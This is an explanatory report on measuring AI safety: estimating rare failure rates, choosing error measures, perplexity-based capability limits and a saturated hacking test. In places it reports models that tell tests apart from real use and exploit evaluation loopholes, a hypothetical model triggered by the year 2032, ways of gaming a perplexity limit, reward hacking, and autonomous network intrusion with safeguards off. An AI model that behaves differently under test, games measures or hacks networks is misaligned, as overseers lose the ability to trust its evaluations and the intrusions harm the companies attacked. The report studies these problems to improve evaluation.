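Comparisons with expert judgment or real outcomes cover only a few tests, mostly of coding and customer service. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 examples from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures but were less useful in practice. In one, a hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases once in use. The collection shows that large gaps occur in many fields, but it can't show how often, because it focuses on examples where things went wrong.

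*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure, 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, and 68% rely on isolated exchanges with a model instead of longer conversations. These figures describe the benchmarks' design but don't show how accurately the benchmarks predict harm. A pass-or-fail test could still predict harm well if its items resembled real use and its grader was accurate.

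Test results often don't show how common each kind of request is in actual use. Suppose two services use models that comply with 10% of dangerous requests. If such requests make up 1 in 1,000 messages on one service and 1 in 10,000 on the other, the failure rates are 10 and 1 per 100,000 messages. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in their implied risk after release.

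They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. This would be a mistake for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, because models fail far more often on them than in ordinary use. A developer has to know how the test items differ from real use before deciding whether to adjust the failure rate up or down.

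The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. It also warns that reliable testing before release is becoming harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This could distort the ranking of models as well as their scores if some models change their behaviour under test more than others do.

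## How to score an evaluation when the failure is too rare to observe

Scoring an evaluation by its error requires knowing the true failure rate. That rate is very hard to find when failures are rare, because a test of ordinary size usually records none.

A clean record doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

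(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and the approximation works when p is small. A model with no failures in 1,000 tests could therefore still fail about 3 times in every 1,000 uses, even if the tests perfectly resemble real use. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator needs 3 million tests without a failure.

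Even very rare failures matter in popular products. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Test records with no failures can't rank models either. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and one that fails once in 100 million uses is almost certain to pass them. Their pass rates will usually be identical, although one model fails 10,000 times as often as the other. Deployment simulation has a similar limit.

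Statisticians have ways of estimating much smaller probabilities from the same number of tests. Researchers can test how accurate these methods are by trying them on problems where they can obtain the answer, as developers of MCMC algorithms do.

### Finding the truth by brute force

The clearest example is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The study used three very small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. Given some text, each of the three predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word.

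The rare event was harmless. Wu and Hilton picked a target token and asked how often it would be the model's first choice, given random input. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and drew the token at each position independently. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Run each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, and count how often each token comes first.
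2. Select up to 256 target tokens whose measured probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.
3. Give each competing method a budget of about 2¹⁶ model calls (65,536), and have it estimate the probability of every target.
4. Compare the estimates with the measured probabilities.

With the smaller budget, even the most common of these targets would appear less than once on average under simple sampling. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, where the results were similar.

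The measured probabilities are estimates too. A target at the bottom of the range came first about five times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its measured probability is nearly half its value. At the top of the range, the standard error is about 0.5% of the value.

### Searching and extrapolating

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the target more likely. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution produces it in 10% of draws, each with a weight of 0.00001. In 1,000 draws, the event will occur about 100 times. The weights then add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million. The standard error is about 9% of the answer. Simple sampling would need about 110 million draws to be as precise.

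A good distribution is hard to find. Wu and Hilton's first version makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the model's score for the target. It treats every position separately, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens. The second version avoids this by using MCMC to sample complete inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score. Either version returns zero if none of its samples triggers the target.

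Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. Just before it predicts a token, the model has an internal state of 512 numbers, from which it calculates a score for every possible token. A method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition records this state for 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each state into a part along a single direction that matters for the target and a part containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and calculates the share in which the target gets the highest score. A sorting trick avoids checking the combinations one by one.

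The calculation is valid if the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. The gain also depends on both parts contributing about equally to the target's score, and there is no gain if one part alone decides the outcome. In an idealised case with a probability of 10⁻⁸, an equal split reduces the number of samples needed from about 100 million to about 10,000.

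A simpler version of extrapolation fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the distribution's tail to estimate how often the target would score highest.

### Choosing a loss for tiny probabilities

A probability is an expectation, so the MSE could in principle score these estimates. But even large relative errors on the rarest events would barely change it. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ when the truth is 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times too high, yet it has almost the same squared error as an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ when the truth is 10⁻⁵, which is only 10% too high.

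Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, then

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero when q equals p and depends only on their ratio, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

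The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The baseline gives every target the same estimate, chosen to minimise the loss. Simple sampling is roughly equivalent to this baseline when the event never appears in the samples.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
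| Extrapolation, two parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best for every model size. The two-part extrapolation beat both versions of importance sampling in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The ranking of the two families didn't change when Wu and Hilton used squared error on a logarithmic scale instead. Even the best method was far from precise on the largest model. Its loss there was 1.48, the same as if every estimate were about 11 times too high.

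These figures also make the methods look better than they would be in practice. Many methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. They tested the formula on targets left out of the fitting, but the fitting still required true probabilities for the other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have these probabilities in a real application. They propose a family of losses that stays finite at zero, so researchers can score the raw estimates.

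Parulekar and Liu also found that the choice of loss can change which method scores better. They compared the two-part extrapolation with a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. The new method did better on two of the three models under a roughly symmetric loss and nearly tied on the third. Under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, including Itakura–Saito, the extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate.

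### Why the losing method still has supporters

Wu and Hilton, who did the research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had hoped extrapolation would work. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the organisation as "ultimately more excited about activation extrapolation methods". Wu and Hilton therefore didn't implement more advanced sampling methods, so the comparison may understate the lead of importance sampling.

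They are optimistic because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which may be impossible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code would take an impractical amount of computing, but estimating that code's probability is easy, because the codes behave like random numbers and are all about equally likely.

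ARC has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a new focus in 2025 on outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network will output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a method using no samples estimated the expected loss of a basic type of wide network more efficiently than sampling did. But those networks had random, untrained weights, so the result doesn't yet show that the approach works on a language model.

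### Larger models and their reference answers

Most of the newer work estimates the probability that a model fails when it answers one fixed prompt. A deployed chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. In Wu and Hilton's work, all the randomness came from the input, because their models always gave the same output for the same input.

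| Study | Models | Source of the reference answer | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 to 4 layers | 4.3 billion random inputs | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models | 10,000 replies per prompt | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | 100,000 replies per prompt | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | The model's own token probabilities | about 10⁻⁹ |

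In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give harmful replies to 313 requests. They drew replies from an altered version of each model that fails more often, then reweighted them to correct for the alteration. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their brute-force results show how misleading a single reply can be. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random replies per request, it had produced at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 replies per request.

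In 10,000 replies, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ occurs once on average, and 37% of the time it doesn't occur at all. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no observed failures when comparing the methods, so we learn little from the comparison about how well the methods work on the rarest failures. They also report estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which nothing in the study can confirm.

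An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, and its false alarms also limit how low a failure rate the evaluation can measure. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate can't fall much below 10⁻⁴, however safe the model is.

Pernice and Aranguri used a different kind of extrapolation. They blended the scores that a model and a less safe variant assign to each possible next token, measured the failure rate at several blends where failures were common, and extended the trend to the original model. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the failure rate is 10% halfway from the variant to the original model and 1% three-quarters of the way, extending the line gives 0.1% for the original.

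Pernice and Aranguri's method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than simple sampling, but on an easier task than estimating a rate. They took prompts with no failures in 100 replies and divided them into those with at least one failure in 100,000 replies and those with none. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random prompt from the first group above one from the second. Making every estimate 100 times too low would not change the score, because the order would stay the same. Their method also beat importance sampling on this task, but their version of importance sampling drew replies directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to stay closer to the original model.

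Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, obtained accurate reference answers for much rarer events. Confirming a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% by simple sampling would take around 100 billion replies. They avoided this by choosing events with a convenient structure, such as a particular word appearing anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up the target's probabilities until it appears or the text ends gives a number whose average is exactly the probability of the event:

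reference = average of Σ P(target comes next | text so far), over the steps before it appears

Every sampled text therefore adds information, even if it doesn't contain the target event. For the rarest events that Yang and colleagues report, the standard error was only about 1% of the probability. The competing methods based their estimates only on whether each text contained the event, as they would have to with a real failure.

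The new method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then uses importance sampling. The training uses the probability that the copy gives the target word at each step as a guide, and a comparable guide may be hard to construct for a complicated real failure. For 50-token texts and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while simple sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the computation used to train the copy, the method needed about 950 times less computation than simple sampling.

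The method saved less computing on events that required three words in a set order. It was 35 times as efficient as simple sampling for the rarest of these, which had a probability of about one in a million. It took about 59 times as much computing as simple sampling for the most common, which had a probability of 0.26%, because training the copy took far more computing than it saved.

So far, researchers have had to choose between realistic failures and accurate reference answers. The studies of harmful replies can verify probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, while those that reach 10⁻⁹ use artificial events. An evaluator who applies a method to a rare and realistic failure has to assume the method is as accurate there as it was in these studies.

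### When the sampler misses part of the failure region

When there is no reference answer, checking the effective sample size may not reveal that a sampler has missed some of the ways a failure happens. The effective sample size can stay high anyway, as it did in the outbreak example when the sampler left out the slow outbreak.

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the true failure rate is one in a million. The new distribution produces the first kind of failure in 20% of draws, but the second in only one draw in a million. Each failure of the first kind has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and each of the second kind 0.5. The table shows what happens in a run of 1,000 draws.

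| Outcome of the run | Chance | Estimated rate | ESS of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first kind appears | 99.9% | 0.5 per million | about 200 |
| The second kind also appears | 0.1% | about 500 per million | about 1 |

Nearly every run has a healthy ESS but gives half the true failure rate. The ESS shows a problem only in the one run in a thousand that finds the failure the others miss, and that run's estimate is 500 times too high. The method is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates.

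Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size (ESS) to adjust their method during training, but warn that it can't show whether the sampler has missed any failures. Comparing the estimates with a reference answer would reveal the underestimate here, because almost every run would give half the true rate.

Even with a reference answer, the MSE can be hard to measure. In the example, the MSE is about 250 times the square of the true rate. But if a researcher repeats the run 100 times, there is a 90% chance that none of the repeats will include the second kind of failure. The measured MSE would then be about 0.25 times the square of the true rate, a thousand times too low.

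Yang and colleagues found a related problem in their own data. An estimate that is too low cannot have a relative squared error above 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. For an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this event showed their largest improvement over simple sampling when measured by relative MSE. They therefore measure error in powers of ten, report the value that 95% of runs stay within, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

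Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a different distribution. Their method starts many replies and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies replies that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If 5 such replies out of 1,000 become 250 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002 instead of 0.001. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping. Poor groups can still make it noisy, so a run that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

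### Searching for the worst case

Some people think estimating rates is the wrong approach to catastrophic risks. If a single failure would be a disaster, developers need to find the inputs that cause it and fix the model. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so the failure rate on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to what they can achieve. Angell and colleagues give some support to this view. They had another AI model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. Rewording could change the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude, and in one case raised it from about one in a million to 19%.

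The failure rate matters even if no failure is acceptable. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Over a billion uses, this is 63% if p is 10⁻⁹ but only 0.1% if p is 10⁻¹². Searching for a failure doesn't tell us which rate is right, because finding none is consistent with both, and finding one shows only that the failure is possible.

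Searching and estimating can also work together. Wu and Hilton point out that you can turn any search method into an importance sampler if you can calculate the weights. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for individual requests to predict the highest failure probability among many new requests. If a share s of requests has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 requests. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Angell and colleagues split the reworded requests at random, so most of the "new" ones were versions of requests they had already used. An attacker's requests might be quite different from the ones already used.

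The hardest case is a model that behaves well until it recognises an unusual situation. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that might act normally until it believes the year is 2032. An evaluator could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice that the details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising details such as the president's name, so that at least a few articles would be convincing. The evaluator would then only need a distribution that includes the trigger somewhere and a method that can detect its tiny probability, perhaps by examining the model's internals.

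An audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution would represent the probability under attack. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them, has a similar problem, because someone still has to think of plausible situations. He wasn't sure this fully answered the question. His reply shows that searching for failures has the same weakness, but it doesn't make the estimated probability a forecast of real failures. If the evaluator invented the distribution, a result of 10⁻¹² depends on how many names and dates its documents included.

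The estimate would therefore serve as an alarm. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident, or harmless mistakes would set off the alarm. For this purpose, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 could still be useful, but an estimate of zero for a model with a hidden trigger would be a complete failure. Researchers could test for this failure by planting triggers in small models, where they would know the right answer.

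## Which quantity and which error measure a decision calls for

How much an error matters depends on what someone will do with the estimate. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 can still serve as a warning, but a developer couldn't use it to decide whether a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who scores evaluations by their error in the target quantity must therefore choose that quantity and decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error.

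### Choosing the quantity

In the outbreak example, the target quantity was the expected number of beds needed, 130. Whether the officials should reserve 130 beds depends on the harm done by reserving too many or too few. If a missing bed and an idle bed do equal harm, they should reserve 140, because each bed beyond the first 70 has a 6/7 chance of being needed and a 1/7 chance of standing idle. If an idle bed does more than six times as much harm as a missing one, they should reserve only 70. If the harm grows with the square of the gap between beds reserved and beds needed, they should reserve 130.

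Forrow and Baker let the user choose f, so their score can handle all of these cases if f is the harm from reserving a given number of beds.

AI safety evaluations usually estimate a failure rate, which counts every failure equally. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity times likelihood, as safety engineers do. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues also show how to convert a benchmark's failure rate into money, and estimate an annual liability on the order of $10,000 for a medium-sized platform.

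Accounting for severity as well as frequency can change which problem looks most urgent. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, fabricated facts were about 20 times as common as help with violent wrongdoing. Help with violence is still the bigger risk if one such reply does more than 20 times as much harm as a fabricated fact.

### How error measures disagree

OpenAI's researchers described their forecasts by multiplicative error but tested them by negative log-likelihood (NLL). Let t be the true rate and p the forecast. When both are small, a wrong forecast raises the expected NLL per reply, compared with forecasting the true rate, by about

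penalty = t ln(t/p) − t + p

The table compares this penalty with three other measures. Rates and the total penalty are both per 100,000 replies. The first row is the forecast for calculator hacking, the last is the forecast for fabricated facts, and the middle two are invented.

| True rate | Forecast | Multiplicative error | Squared error | NLL penalty | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
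| 35.2 | 1.7 | 21 | 1,122 | 73 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 1,444 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 322.3 | 127.2 | 2.5 | 38,064 | 105 | 0.6 |

The first two misses are almost equally bad by multiplicative error, but the NLL penalty for the first is about 18 times as large, because for a given ratio between forecast and truth the penalty is proportional to the true rate. The miss on fabricated facts is the smallest in the table by multiplicative error and the largest by NLL. An average of NLL across categories therefore depends mostly on the common misbehaviours, whether or not they are the harmful ones.

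The measures also differ in whether they penalise overestimates or underestimates more. For a given true rate, NLL penalises a forecast that is ten times too high nearly five times as much as one that is ten times too low. The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used for rare outputs, penalises the low forecast more, by the same ratio. If the failure is dangerous, underestimating its rate is usually the worse mistake, and NLL penalises that mistake less.

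For forecasts near the truth, the NLL penalty is approximately (t − p)²/(2t), the squared error divided by twice the true rate. The approximation to the KL divergence has the same form. A miss of 2 per 100,000 incurs a penalty of about 0.2 when the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and about 0.02 when it is 100.

The best number for an uncertain forecaster to report depends on the error measure. Suppose a developer believes that the rate is 2 per 100,000 with probability 80% and 52 per 100,000 with probability 20%. Reporting the expected rate, 12, minimizes the expected squared error, NLL and Itakura–Saito loss, but reporting about 5 minimizes the average multiplicative error. If a regulator allows releases only when the forecast is below 10, a developer judged by multiplicative error has a reason that looks honest for reporting a number that passes, even though the expected rate would not.

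### A small error and a wrong decision

Suppose the limit for release is 10 failures per 100,000 replies and the true rate is 9. One method forecasts 11 and another forecasts 3. The forecast of 11 is better by every measure in the table above. For example, its multiplicative error is 1.2, compared with 3 for the other forecast. But a developer who relied on the forecast of 11 would block a release that is within the limit, while the forecast of 3 would lead to the right decision.

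Decision theorists measure the harm with a loss that depends on the decision and the truth. Regret is the loss from the decision someone took minus the loss from the best decision available. To put numbers on it, suppose the limit is a break-even point, so the benefit of 100,000 replies is worth as much as the harm from 10 failures. The regret is then:

- zero if the forecast and the true rate are on the same side of the limit
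- |t − 10| if they are on opposite sides

The forecast of 11 has a regret of 1, and the forecast of 3 has none. Wrongly blocking a model gives a regret of at most 10, because a rate can't be below zero, while wrongly releasing one can give a much higher regret.

The forecast of 3 was right by luck, and a score for the method has to average out that luck. A method that always forecasts 3 would lead to the release of every model. If the next model had a true rate of 60, the regret would be 50.

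Regret can't exceed the error in this example. When the forecast and the truth are on opposite sides of the limit, the truth is closer to the limit than to the forecast. A small error can therefore cause a wrong decision, but the regret will also be small. This guarantee fails if exceeding the limit carries a fixed penalty. If a regulator fines any developer whose model turns out to exceed 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 9.9 for a true rate of 10.1 costs the developer the whole fine.

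Average regret measures decision quality most directly, but it makes poor use of scarce data. Most forecasts lead to the right decision and so have zero regret, which means a handful of releases would rarely show which of two methods is better. Nobody observes the regret from wrongly blocking a model either, since a blocked model has no production rate. Squared error and NLL use the size of every observed miss, so they are worth keeping even when regret is what matters.

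### Loss-calibrated inference

*Approximate Inference for the Loss-Calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) takes the loss of the decision into account when approximating the posterior. If the posterior is exact, a user can do the inference first and consider the loss afterwards. An approximate posterior has errors, and the loss determines which of them harm the decision.

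Their example is a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. Shutting it down causes a moderate loss at any temperature, but keeping it running above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. Suppose, to add numbers, that the loss is 1 for a shutdown and 1,000 for a meltdown, so the operator should shut the plant down if the probability of overheating is above 0.1%. The true posterior has a small peak above the critical temperature, containing 1% of the probability. An approximation that omits this peak but matches everything else has a KL divergence of only 0.01. An operator who trusts it keeps the plant running, with an expected loss of 10 instead of 1, so the expected regret is 9.

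Loss-calibrated inference fits the approximation and chooses the decision together. It uses a utility, a positive number that is higher when a decision turns out better, and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the decision fixed, and fit the approximation to the posterior multiplied by the utility of that decision.
2. Hold the approximation fixed, and choose the decision with the highest average log utility under it.

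Each step raises or leaves unchanged a lower bound on the log expected utility. The first step makes the approximation more accurate where accuracy affects the decision. Forrow and Baker's allocation rule does something similar for a single f by allocating more simulations where |f − μ| is large.

The drawback is that the user has to state the losses in advance and repeat the work if they change. Evaluators can apply the same idea to planning AI tests without any special algorithm. If the limit for one failure is 10 per 100,000 and the first results suggest a rate of 200 per 100,000, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on a different failure whose rate could still be above or below its limit.

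### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026, AI developers began a public argument over which quantity a safety limit should use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

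Perplexity depends on the probability a model assigns to each token that actually comes next in a text. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean better prediction. "Loss" here measures a model's predictions, whereas regret and NLL measure the error of a forecast about a model.

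Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Developers measure loss on the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code, so the measurement leaves out everything gained at that stage.

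机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last two columns apply invented limits, a minimum loss of 0.89 and a maximum capability score of 140.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under the loss limit | Under the capability limit |
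|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Blocked |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |

No loss limit would block o3 and allow GPT-4.5, although o3 is more capable. A loss limit also could not separate three generations of Claude Sonnet, which all have a loss of 0.279 but have capability scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

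Kaplan's examples come from a period when reinforcement learning was improving quickly. Over a longer period, both measures improved. By Fable 5.2, the loss of Anthropic's models had fallen to 0.237 and their capability score had risen to 179.4. Loss ranks models correctly in its limiting regime, where the models have had similar training after the first stage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models that predict text equally well, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this carried over to the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially if a limit left labs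 with no other way to improve their models.

These comparisons leave out one advantage of perplexity, which is that a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, while there is still time to stop. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also values it because it summarises broad ability in one number and might warn of abilities that no benchmark yet tests. But such a warning is hard to act on if nobody knows what a given value means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, but notes that differences in data and in how models divide text into tokens make it hard to compare across companies.

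A capability score is also a proxy. Kaplan's stated concern is that AI might improve itself without human oversight, which a combined benchmark score doesn't measure. Anthropic's proposal therefore keeps loss as an early warning and adds the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues for tracking AI's share of the work of building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These quantities bear more directly on the decision but are much harder to measure than loss.

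### Gaming a chosen measure

A proxy can become unreliable once people have a reason to change its value. Developers usually want their models to look strong, but under a capability limit they would benefit from making their models look weak.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. A milder version would be harder to notice. If one token in 1,000 contains the letter and a developer makes those tokens a million times less likely, the loss rises by ln(1,000,000)/1,000, or about 0.014, and the model would be almost as useful as before.

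Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch crude tricks but worry about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, or change how it divides text into tokens, for reasons unrelated to the limit. According to Kaplan, as reported by 机器之心, loss is especially vulnerable because customers don't pay for low loss, so making it worse costs a company almost nothing. To lower a capability score, a company has to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

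That argument is weaker for models a company doesn't sell. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November, which customers couldn't use, scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. A developer could understate an internal model's score without losing sales, so a limit on capability would depend on outside evaluators with access to such models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to allowing that access.

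A limit can also change what developers do even when they aren't deceiving anyone. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour fell as the underlying model became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested.

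Training compute, the older measure, already has this kind of problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set capability records, used less. Better algorithms let developers build stronger models with less compute, so nobody needed to cheat to stay below the threshold.

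Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on perplexity. They think labs could amend a flawed standard once it exists, and they see the measures it lacks as a reason to add to it. Their strongest reservation is that research would continue under the limit. A company that later broke the limit could advance very quickly using methods it had saved up, even though its measured perplexity had stayed constant for months.

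### When every run succeeds

Even a sound measure stops being informative when every model gets the top score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the multiple-choice exam MMLU as an example. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, close to the practical maximum, which is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

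Scores on a December 2026 test of hacking ability reached the maximum much faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra.

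Twelve successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, but they don't show which of the two models is the better hacker or whether the next model is better than both.

Models with the same pass rate can still differ in how much a successful attack costs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run used an estimated $50 of computing. Suppose one model always succeeds at $50 per attack and another always succeeds at $5,000. A criminal with $500 can attack ten companies with the first and none with the second. A government deciding how urgently companies should improve their security needs to know how many attackers can afford an attack, so cost is closer to its target quantity than the pass rate is.

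The $50 is still only a rough guide to what a real attack would cost. It comes from the quickest of 12 runs, and a typical run may cost more. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A cost comparison between models tested under the same conditions is more reliable than the dollar figure.

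### One score for many users

Publishers of AI evaluations, like developers of inference software, can't know every way people will use their results. A government planning cyber defences, a regulator with a release limit and a company buying a chatbot need different quantities and have different losses. This is the main objection to scoring by a chosen target, and it seems to favour generic scores, which don't require choosing one.

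Forrow and Baker answer that the effective sample size's independence from f is "an illusion", because how well that size approximates the error still depends on f. Each error measure for failure rates similarly contains a choice, which a short calculation makes explicit.

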